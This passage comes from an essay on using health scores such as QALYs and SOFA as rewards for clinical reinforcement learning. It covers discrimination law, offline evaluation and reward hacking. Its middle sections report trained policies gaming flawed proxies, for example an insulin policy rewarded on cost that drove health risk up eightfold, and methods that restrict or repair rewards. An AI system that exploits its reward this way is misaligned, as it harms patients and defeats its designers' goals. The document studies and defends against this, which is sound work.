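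Later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, completed in October 2025. Under the scheme, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The age mix of recipients under the scheme has changed by more than chance would explain, while the median age of adults joining the list has stayed between 54 and 56. Changes in the supply of livers and the covid-19 pandemic also affected these years, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the score.

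Doctors and random allocation still decide who receives some livers. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that about 10% of livers at the non-urgent stage are randomly allocated to a separate group of patients with unusual syndromes, whose need a survival prediction may not capture. Centers can decline an offer, and one patient received 34 offers, compared with a median of two. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to centers, whose doctors choose the recipient. Officials also updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 they set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without liver cancer.

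A younger patient can lose under this score even though nobody assigned less value to her life. Something similar happened with an American program that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the program predicted health costs as a proxy for need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, so they were sicker at the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

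### American law on coverage

US law restricts QALYs more directly than British law does, but many of the restrictions concern what insurers pay for. The oldest is section 1182(e) of the Affordable Care Act, quoted in a letter to the government from AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy patient organization. The section bars the health secretary from using a cost-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts life because of disability, to decide coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. It does not apply to a hospital's treatment policy.

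Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds, which includes most hospitals. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on value assessment, § 84.57 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Value assessment methods*, 2024). The rule bars recipients of HHS funds from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to get it.

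HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) does not ban QALYs outright. Researchers may use them, and payers may count improvements in quality of life, which often helps people with disabilities. Some commenters argued that QALYs can't be discriminatory when they value a treatment more highly than a simple count of life-years would. HHS disagreed, saying that extra credit for improving quality of life does not excuse discounting the value of extending life. It added that a summary measure may be unlawful even if only one of its components applies the discount. A designer therefore could not safely hide the discount by mixing QALYs with other rewards.

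*Antidiscrimination Protections for People with Disabilities* (Douglas, 2024) describes value assessment methods as tools payers use to decide which treatments to cover. HHS's examples mostly concern drug prices and lists of covered drugs, but the wording of § 84.57 also covers the "provision or withdrawal" of any service. A hospital that used a QALY-trained policy to decide whether the amputee gets a life-prolonging drug could plausibly violate that section. Training and testing the same policy on old records would probably count as research.

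### American law on treatment

Section 84.56, also part of the 2024 rule, applies more clearly to decisions at the bedside. Under it, a hospital may not deny treatment because it believes that life with a disability is worth less. HHS describes a likely violation in which a doctor refuses a ventilator to a patient with Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia because he expects her quality of life to be poor even if she recovers. A doctor would also violate the rule by denying life-saving treatment because he thinks the patient would be better off dead. A policy that withheld antibiotics because of a negative utility would automate the same judgment.

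Doctors may still withhold treatment that would not work, and patients may refuse it for any reason. HHS gives the example of a person with advanced dementia and cancer. Her doctor may explain that chemotherapy would prolong her life only briefly and have unpleasant side effects, and she or her representative may decline it. But the doctor may not pressure them to decline because of her dementia. The law therefore allows a patient's own view of her quality of life to determine her treatment, but not somebody else's view that her life has less value.

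A policy trained on survival may still violate discrimination law. During the covid-19 pandemic, HHS found that many algorithms in state and hospital plans for rationing critical care discriminated against disabled or older people. Some excluded patients with certain disabilities, while others considered factors that can be discriminatory, such as long-term survival prospects. Severity scores can also put disabled patients at a disadvantage when hospitals rank patients by total SOFA score. A woman who has never been able to speak loses four points on the Glasgow Coma Scale even when she is well, which adds two points to her SOFA score. A reward based on changes in SOFA would mostly remove this disadvantage.

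Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability. Under its 2024 rule, § 92.210 applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these include any tool that supports clinical decisions, from software to a paper flowchart for triage. A learned treatment policy therefore qualifies. Douglas adds that health providers have a continuing duty to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination. An American hospital using a liver score with age as an input would have to examine the score, though the rule does not make every use of age illegal.

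Courts struck down parts of both 2024 rules in 2025 and 2026, but apparently not these provisions. On 23 September 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down the Section 504 provisions on integration, which required recipients to serve disabled people in the community where appropriate instead of segregating them in institutions. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not include § 84.56 or § 84.57 in its list of the main provisions affected. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) confirms that the order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule in place.

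In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule to the extent that they treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list § 92.210 among those parts and states that the other provisions remain in force.

Enforcement of the regulation is less certain than its wording. The Texas order followed a settlement, and NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had declined to defend its own rules. A government that abandons one part of a regulation may put little effort into enforcing the rest.

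### How NICE uses the same number

In England, NICE uses QALYs to judge whether a treatment is worth its price, a use that Congress ruled out in Medicare. NICE also makes adjustments that a simple reward would omit. According to its assessment of how the new value set affects equality, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), committees multiply a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition causes a large enough loss of future health, so a gain of 0.5 QALYs counts as 0.60 or 0.85. Committees can also accept a higher cost per QALY for treatments that reduce health inequalities, and use another measure when the EQ-5D is unsuitable for a condition.

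The Equality Act 2010 requires NICE to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality, but it does not forbid every method that leaves a disabled group worse off. NICE acknowledges that the new values are likely to disproportionately disadvantage disabled people whose treatments improve their lives without prolonging them. It still adopted the values, and promised to brief its committees on who might lose. The American rule on value assessment would not address this loss because it concerns only the value of longer life.

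NICE also makes most of its decisions for everyone with a condition or for broad groups of patients. If it approves a drug for heart infections, the amputee can have it on the same terms as his neighbor, because the calculation used the health of an average patient. A learned policy that includes his amputation in its state could apply the 0.60 to him personally. A designer can prevent this by calculating the reward only from the condition under treatment. But the policy still needs the amputation in its state to predict side effects. If he walks on crutches, a drug that weakens his grip would harm him more than it would his neighbor.

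## What happens when a policy pushes an imperfect score as high as it can

Researchers usually defend a health score by showing that patients with better scores have better outcomes. That evidence comes from ordinary care, where doctors seldom choose a treatment for its effect on the score. A policy trained to maximize the score searches for the plan that scores highest, and the correlation may not hold for that plan. Machine learning researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward in ways that fail to serve the underlying goal or that harm it.

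An imperfect score can fail for several reasons when a policy pushes it as high as it can. The search for higher scores favors plans whose benefit the score overstates. It can also take patients into conditions that doctors rarely see, or change a sign of illness without changing the illness.

### High scores contain lucky errors

Suppose the score of a treatment plan is its true benefit plus an error. Benefit and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The designer sees only the score. For a plan with a given score,

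expected benefit = score × (variance of benefit) / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

A plan that scores 3 therefore has an expected benefit of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are error. Errors average zero across all plans, but plans whose errors raise their scores are more likely to score 3. The same thing happens when a transplant service offers a liver to the patient with the highest predicted benefit.

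In this simple case, maximizing the score is harmless, though the expected benefit is less than the score. A plan that scores 6 has an expected benefit of 3, and a higher score still means a better plan on average. Maximizing is more dangerous when the score is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose doctors have rarely tried 1% of the plans, and the error for these has a variance of 9. Their expected benefit is only a tenth of their score. A rarely tried plan that scores 6 has an expected benefit of 0.6, so a familiar plan that scores 3 is the better choice, but the policy picks the rarely tried one. Rarely tried plans would make up about 96% of the plans that score above 6.

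A designer who knows roughly how large the score's errors are can correct for them by lowering the scores of rarely tried plans. Several offline learning algorithms do a crude version of this by reducing the estimated return of actions that are rare in the records. This helps with errors caused by too little data, but if the score leaves out something patients care about, more records will not remove the error.

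### Outside the range of ordinary care

Suppose most septic patients in a hospital's records have a mean arterial pressure between 55 and 85 mmHg, and those with higher pressure survive more often. A policy rewarded for higher pressure can keep increasing the vasopressor dose until the pressure reaches 110. Hardly any patient in the records was on enough of the drug to reach that level, so the correlation is not evidence that doing so is safe. Collecting more records from the same hospital would not help much, because its doctors do not treat patients this way.

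*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that captures this problem. The definition is relative to a base policy, which in medicine could be clinicians' usual practice. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

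*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward. That worst case has no lower limit in situations the base policy never reaches. A high correlation in hospital records is therefore reassuring only about treatment that resembles what those hospitals already do.

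### Two trials in which a better score meant more deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. It first gave patients a drug, then randomized those whose extra beats the drug had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, a difference of about 48 deaths per 1,000 patients.

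The drugs reduced extra beats, but the beats were largely a sign of damaged heart muscle, which the drugs did not repair. The drugs themselves could also set off a fatal rhythm. A policy rewarded for fewer extra beats would have learned to prescribe the drugs widely. Better measurement would not have prevented this, because doctors could already count extra beats accurately. More records of untreated patients would only have confirmed that extra beats predict death.

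Lowering blood sugar is a more reasonable target, since high blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The ACCORD trial enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, and compared two targets for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. Doctors aimed for 7.0% to 7.9% in the standard group and below 6.0% in the intensive group, and reached about 7.5% and 6.4%. Over three and a half years, 203 patients died in the standard group and 257 in the intensive group, so the investigators stopped the intensive treatment early.

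The intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks, and nobody has fully explained the extra deaths. Suggested causes include dangerously low blood sugar, which was about three times as common in that group, and the combinations of drugs that patients needed to reach the target. Unlike suppressing extra heartbeats, lowering blood sugar does prevent some harm. The extra deaths occurred when doctors lowered it further than usual, and a reward for lower HbA1c would keep rising well below the level where doctors normally stop.

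### Which proxies are safe to maximize?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can rule out reward hacking. It defines a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching to a policy that scores higher on an unhackable proxy can never lower the true reward.

They proved that this standard is extremely hard to meet. If a policy may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The one exception is when the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value, and a proxy that does this is useless for training.

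Suppose a hospital is comparing three policies for septic shock, and the proxy and the true reward rank them in the same order from worst to best. A fourth policy chooses at random for each patient, following the best policy 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 |
| Best | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 6 | 6 |

The proxy ranks the middle policy above the coin toss, but the true reward ranks it below. This can be avoided only if the middle policy lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both measures. The same condition applies to every policy, so the two rewards must rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also found that it doesn't help to consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

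With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable here because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth just 2.5.

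SOFA also adds up points as if they were interchangeable. One treatment might improve a patient's clotting and liver scores by a point each, while another improves her kidney score by one point and keeps her off dialysis. She may well prefer the second treatment, even though the first lowers her total SOFA score more.

The theorem shows that a pair of wrongly ranked policies exists, but not that training will find them or that the difference matters to patients. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy may still be safe if the optimization is limited. The theorem does mean, however, that designers cannot prove a practical health score safe just by refining it. They need to know which wrong rankings training is likely to find.

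### A lower SOFA score without the drug

A candidate is easy to construct from SOFA's scoring table, because treating the woman with pneumonia for low blood pressure made her score worse. If she needed more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, a high dose, her circulation score in the original version would rise from 1 to 4.

Suppose the reward at every four-hour step is minus the SOFA score. A day on high-dose norepinephrine adds 3 points to the score at each of six steps, or 18 in total. Leaving the patient's blood pressure low may injure the kidneys, which SOFA also measures. If kidney failure adds 3 points at each step for five days, the total is 90. If we ignore discounting and any other harm, the policy would withhold the drug unless doing so raised the risk of kidney failure by more than 20 percentage points. Few doctors would accept an increase close to that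 large.

A reward for changes in SOFA has less of this problem. The policy loses three points when the patient starts the drug and regains them when she stops it, provided the records continue until then. If the records would end sooner, the policy can gain points by stopping the drug shortly before the last measurement.

The original table also has no entry for vasopressin. If a doctor adds it and can then lower a patient's norepinephrine from 0.12 to 0.09, the patient's score falls from 4 to 3, although she is now on two drugs. OVISS, the policy that decides when to add vasopressin, earned points for a fall in SOFA as well as for a lower norepinephrine dose. If Kalimouttou and colleagues scored SOFA by the original table, this substitution could earn both. That might partly explain why the policy starts vasopressin so often, but early vasopressin may also help patients. Retraining the policy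 without those points would be one way to find out.

### How MedGym scores vasopressors

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, present a recent benchmark in which the same weakness is more pronounced. They used intensive care records to build 770 simulated patients with sepsis, on whom researchers can train and test policies. A policy controls oxygen, vasopressors and intravenous fluids. Its reward is

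−(SOFA-based score) − λ × (vasopressor dose)

where λ sets the size of an extra penalty for the drug. The score covers the lungs, liver, brain, kidneys and circulation, with smooth curves instead of whole-point steps. It measures circulation only by the vasopressor dose. Blood pressure is not among the six variables that describe a patient, so one with dangerously low pressure and no drug gets the same circulation score as one whose pressure is normal. The reward counts the dose twice, once in the score and once in the penalty.

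Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the treatment as well as the patient. They added the penalty to discourage unnecessarily aggressive vasopressor use, and they monitor safety separately by counting how many of three limits a patient crosses: lactate of 4 mmol/L or more, oxygen saturation of 88% or less, and a high vasopressor dose. A separate check is useful because it can reveal harm that the reward misses, but this one is poorly suited to detecting undertreatment. It has no limit for low blood pressure, and it counts a high dose against the policy a third time. Even the lactate limit may not help, because vasopressors raise lactate in the simulator's simplified physiology, although a component learned from the records can offset this.

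Wang and colleagues tested one set of policies, each trained on a group of similar patients, with fixed and with flexible timing of treatment. With flexible timing, the average SOFA-based score improved slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but the safety check worsened slightly, as the share of time with lactate below 4 fell from 91% to 88%. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and the team trained each policy only once.

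The formula makes it possible for a policy to improve its score by withholding vasopressors, but nobody has shown this happening in this benchmark. To observe it, researchers would need a simulator that includes blood pressure. They could train one policy with the vasopressor dose in its reward and another without it, then compare how each treats patients with low blood pressure.

MedGym's second version, for acute low blood pressure, does include pressure and sets a target range of 65 to 80 mmHg, but its measure of safe time checks only the lower limit. One set of policies averaged 81 mmHg, just above the range, and a policy that held patients at 120 would count as safe all the time. Using this measure as a reward would therefore lead to too much of the drug instead of too little.

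### Insulin for simulated patients

The clearest medical demonstrations of reward hacking come from a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Every five minutes, a policy receives the patient's recent blood sugar readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. Researchers have used it with two opposite pairs of rewards, which are easy to confuse.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to reduce a health measure, the risk from unhealthy blood sugar levels. Their true reward favored the lowest expected cost for a patient with little money, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit caused by low blood sugar and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Policies with larger neural networks reduced the health risk more than those with smaller ones, but they also gave more insulin, and their treatment cost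 more overall. At these prices, a policy that gives ten extra units a day adds about $1,170 a year, so it would have to prevent nearly one emergency visit a year to offset that cost.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the patient. Someone with good insurance would probably be glad of the lower risk. For someone who rations insulin because of its price, the health measure left out something important, and a more capable policy made that omission more harmful.

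Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic and a pandemic. In five of the nine cases, more capable policies did worse on the true reward. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so correlation was not enough to prevent the problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard measure of the patient's health risk as the true reward rather than the proxy. Their proxy is mainly the cost of treatment. The base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and values closer to zero mean less risk to health.

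| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with doses kept close to the base policy's | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with patients' conditions and doses kept close to the base policy's | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The policy trained on cost alone made the health risk more than eight times as high as under the base policy. It saved money on insulin while the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues' graphs show that this policy reaches situations where the proxy reward is high but the true reward is low.

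This experiment is weak evidence about QALYs or SOFA. We would expect a policy rewarded for saving money on insulin to give too little of it, whereas a health score would penalize at least some of the damage. The experiment is more useful for learning how to limit such damage, because the flawed reward stayed the same while the restrictions on the policy changed.

### Why similar doses were not enough

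Keeping the policy's doses close to the base policy's prevented the disaster but brought no improvement. This is because small differences in dose add up over the 5,760 decisions in a simulated 20-day course of treatment. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy at any single decision, but the patient's blood sugar can still drift to a dangerous level. Restricting the conditions that patients end up in prevents this drift. With that restriction, training on the flawed reward achieved 86% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward.

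Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for this kind of restriction. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D))

D measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Each combination of condition and dose has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. D is the average of this ratio over the combinations that the new policy reaches, minus 1.

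Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If the average ratio is 2.5, D is 1.5 and the true reward improves by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the ratio is 5, D is 4 and the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced. The formula no longer guarantees an improvement once the ratio passes about 3.8, or about 2.3 if r is 0.5. It does not apply if the new policy reaches a situation that never occurs under the base policy.

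The insulin result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried restrictions of different strengths and report the one with the best true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure. However, they found that restricting patients' conditions worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

### Repairing the reward or preparing for the worst

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) changes the reward instead of restricting the policy. Its algorithm first trains a policy on the flawed reward. Somebody then compares courses of treatment from this policy with those from a reference policy and judges which is better. If the flawed reward ranks the two courses the other way, the algorithm learns a correction, mainly by lowering the reward for what happened in the worse course.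 It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

In the insulin simulator, where the proxy was again the cost of treatment, this worked better than keeping the policy close to the reference policy and needed fewer judgments than learning a reward from scratch. But when the researchers trained a new policy on the corrected reward for much longer than they had during the repair, its true reward eventually fell. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The researchers advise training the final policy for about as long as the policies used in the repair.

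The judgments came from a formula based on the true reward, with some random noise. A doctor making them would have to compare two 20-day courses with thousands of insulin doses in each. The method also requires data on how the flawed policy affects patients before it can correct the reward. A simulator can provide that data, but collecting it in a hospital would mean using the flawed policy to treat people.

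The method of Liu, Sun and Zheng needs no judgments. It assumes that the true reward could be any reward with the given correlation to the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their guarantee resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' but is slightly tighter. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and an average ratio of 2.5, the guaranteed gain is 0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.33. Across their test environments, the method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case, which it was designed to improve, but a patient's actual interests may be far from the worst case. A designer also has to supply the correlation, which is hard to estimate when nobody can measure the true reward.

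### Staying close to clinicians' practice

Most clinical designers can use a simpler defense and keep the policy close to what clinicians already do, as Komorowski and colleagues did with the AI Clinician. This reduces two of the dangers, because the policy has fewer chances to pick a rarely tried plan whose score has a large error, and patients are less likely to end up in conditions the records do not cover.

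Limiting how far the policy can depart from current practice restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 90% of similar patients and treatment B to the other 10%. If B saves five more lives per 100 patients than A, switching everyone to B would save 4.5 more lives per 100 than current practice. If the designer lets the policy at most double how often it uses any treatment, only 20% of patients get B and the gain is 0.5 lives. If B instead saves five fewer lives per 100, the same limit reduces the loss from 4.5 lives to 0.5. The limit removes eight ninths of the gain or the loss, and the designer has to set it without knowing whether B is better or worse.

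How much a restricted policy can improve depends on the problem. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the best restricted policy achieved only 21% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, compared with 86% for insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that when the reference policy is poor, a tight restriction keeps the new policy nearly as poor, while a loose one lets it exploit the reward again. Intensive care doctors are a much better reference, which is a reason to start with a fairly tight restriction.

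Hospitals would also find it hard to use the version that worked best, which compares the conditions that patients end up in. Laidlaw and colleagues made that comparison by running their policy in the simulator. A hospital would need a model that predicts how patients respond to treatment they never received, and any error in the model would weaken the protection. Without such a model, designers can still compare a policy's doses with doctors' doses in the records and limit how far they differ, but they may miss the slow drift that occurred with insulin.

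Comparing a policy with trusted practice can also help flag harmful policies. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that flag a policy when its actions differ too much from a trusted policy's. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, they measured how often a detector rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Every detector they describe in detail scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

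Even a perfect restriction would not protect patients from mistakes that are already part of ordinary care. Such a restriction would probably have prevented the extra deaths in ACCORD, because few doctors were pushing blood sugar that low. But drugs that suppress extra heartbeats were already in common use when CAST began, so a policy that stayed close to cardiologists' practice at that time would have kept prescribing them.

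## How a training target could be validated

Keeping a policy close to doctors' usual practice limits the harm a bad target can do, but it does not show whether the target is good. Most researchers look for evidence of that in hospital records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 45 had evaluated their policies only on past data. Such evaluations can expose a bad policy, but they reveal much less about the target because the standard methods assume the target is correct.

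### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Weighted importance sampling averages the returns of real patients, but gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would. For each decision, researchers divide the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would. They multiply these ratios over the patient's stay to get a weight, w. If G is the patient's return, the estimated value of the policy is

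Σ(w × G) / Σw

Suppose the records contain two patients with septic shock. One survived, for a return of 100, and the other died, for a return of −100. Each patient's care involved two decisions, and at each one clinicians choose the recorded treatment half the time in such cases. The policy would choose the recorded treatment with probability 0.8 at each of the survivor's decisions and 0.2 at each of the other patient's.

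Survivor: w = (0.8 / 0.5)² = 2.56

Patient who died: w = (0.2 / 0.5)² = 0.16

The estimate is (256 − 16) / 2.72, or about 88, although the two patients' actual returns average zero, because nearly all the weight falls on the survivor. Researchers measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 1.1 patients instead of 2. Over the 18 decisions of a three-day stay, the survivor's weight would grow to about 4,700 and the other patient's would shrink to almost zero. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) capped the largest 0.1% of weights so that a few patients would not dominate the result.

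Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's return without using weights. Researchers train a model to predict the return from giving a treatment in a particular state and following the policy afterward. For every recorded step, the prediction should equal the patient's reward plus the discounted prediction for her next state, assuming that the policy chooses her next treatment. If a patient receives no reward now and the model predicts a return of 60 from her next state, then with a discount factor of 0.99, the researchers adjust the prediction for her current state and treatment toward 59.4. They repeat this over all the records until the predictions settle. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes the method as more stable than importance sampling when a policy differs greatly from clinicians' practice.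 However, the model has to extrapolate to treatments that few similar patients received.

Both methods use the reward to measure how well each patient did. Suppose the survivor in the example left the hospital dependent on dialysis, and a different designer assigns that outcome a reward of −50 instead of 100. With the same records, the importance sampling estimate of the same policy's value becomes about −53, and nothing in the records shows which designer is right.

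### A gain that disappeared with a corrected reward

Rhee (2026) found in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* that the choice of reward can also distort the evaluation itself. Rhee used a Korean stroke registry to train policies that chose among six treatments, consisting of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin. Each patient's treatment was chosen soon after the stroke and again at discharge. Rhee tried 14 rewards and ran the main three-month comparisons on 44,894 patients from 20 hospitals.

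The standard reward came mostly from the patient's disability after three months, on the 0-to-6 modified Rankin scale:

−(disability grade) / 6 − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the grade was 0 or 1

Fitted Q-evaluation put the policy's value 0.0069 above the doctors'. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One grade of disability is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is roughly equivalent to improving one patient in 16 by one grade. That would be small for each patient but worth having across a national health service.

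Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability grade from the registry data, excluding treatment. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in the grades. The corrected reward uses only the difference between the actual and predicted grades. Suppose a woman with a mild stroke has a predicted grade of 1 and an actual grade of 1, while a man with a severe stroke has a predicted grade of 4 and an actual grade of 3. Ignoring the bonus, the original reward is −0.17 for her and −0.50 for him. The corrected reward is 0 for her and +0.17 for him, because he did better than predicted.

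| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Standard, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Corrected disability, uncorrected penalty | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Corrected disability, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Corrected disability, corrected penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
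| Corrected disability after one year | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

With both parts corrected, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The reward partly reflects how ill patients were before treatment, and the evaluation incorrectly attributes this to the treatment. For example, if a policy favors a drug that doctors mostly give after mild strokes, those patients' good recoveries can make the policy look better than it is.

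A correction based only on what doctors knew before treatment should not have changed the result. It shifts a patient's total reward by the same amount whatever treatment she gets, so an exact evaluation would find the same difference between the policy and the doctors with or without it. The one-year results test this best, because the two rewards differ only in whether Rhee subtracts the average grade or each patient's predicted grade. Most of the 0.0133 was therefore probably an error in training or evaluation. The three-month comparison is a weaker test, because the corrected reward also drops the terms for death and for near-complete recovery.

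The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Murray and colleagues use 1.46 as an example for vasopressin, while Rhee calculated 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101. Rhee's figure is probably too high because of an unusual conversion, but a lower one would not have revealed the problem. The confounding came from illness that the registry had recorded and that was already affecting the reward.

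The correction may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it could hide up to 27% of a true treatment effect. At that limit, the gain of 0.0033 would be about 0.0045, which is still very small. Rhee describes the prediction model's inputs as available at admission, but lists disability at discharge and length of stay among the variables removed from the same set before training the policy. If the prediction model kept those variables, the correction subtracted part of the effect of treatment, and the error could be larger because the 27% estimate does not cover this.

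Other features of the study also made a large gain unlikely. About 98% of the information about patients was the same at both decisions, and most patients who needed anticoagulants already got them. A separate analysis found that none of the treatments it compared significantly reduced repeat strokes. One preliminary reward weighted disability grades by health utility, and its estimated gain was −0.0020, with an interval that included zero. This doesn't count against health utilities as a target, because none of the other preliminary rewards Rhee reports produced a clear gain either.

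### A good target can produce a bad policy

Researchers may blame a policy's reward for poor performance that was caused by how they prepared the data. Most sepsis studies group records into four-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) examines this choice because it may misrepresent how patients' conditions change. For example, if a nurse measures high blood sugar at 1:00 p.m. and increases the patient's insulin at 1:14, both events fall in the step from noon to 4 p.m.

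If the patient's state includes all the measurements from that step, it may include blood sugar readings taken after the insulin was increased. The policy then learns from information that it won't have when it chooses a dose. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined this misalignment in sepsis. Frost and colleagues explain that the recommended solution is to describe the state using measurements from the previous step. But in this example, the high reading at 1:00 would then appear to come after the increase in insulin, as if the insulin had raised the patient's blood sugar.

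Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the pairs they studied in intensive care records, where a nurse or doctor had changed the insulin dose after a high or low reading. They then trained policies in the insulin simulator, using a reward based on the health risk from blood sugar. Two of the three algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician that had generated the data when decisions kept their original timing, but all three did worse than that clinician with four-hour steps. The reward measured the same thing in both cases, so the failure was not evidence against the target.

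Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the failure. On the grouped data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that actually only matched the baseline or fell short of it. It was fairly accurate on data with the original timing. Anyone comparing two targets should therefore first check that the result holds when they change the length and alignment of the steps.

### Judging a reward by survival and SOFA

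The developers of *medR* check a reward before training on it. They had a language model write candidate rewards for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, then compared the candidates on three measures. For the most important one, they calculated how closely each patient's total reward correlated with

(1 if the patient survived) + (share of steps in which SOFA was close to its starting value)

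The other two measures favor rewards that rely on recent measurements and rewards that are high when patients improve on low doses. Survival is not part of the rewards, so it is a partly independent check. The correlation for sepsis was 0.68.

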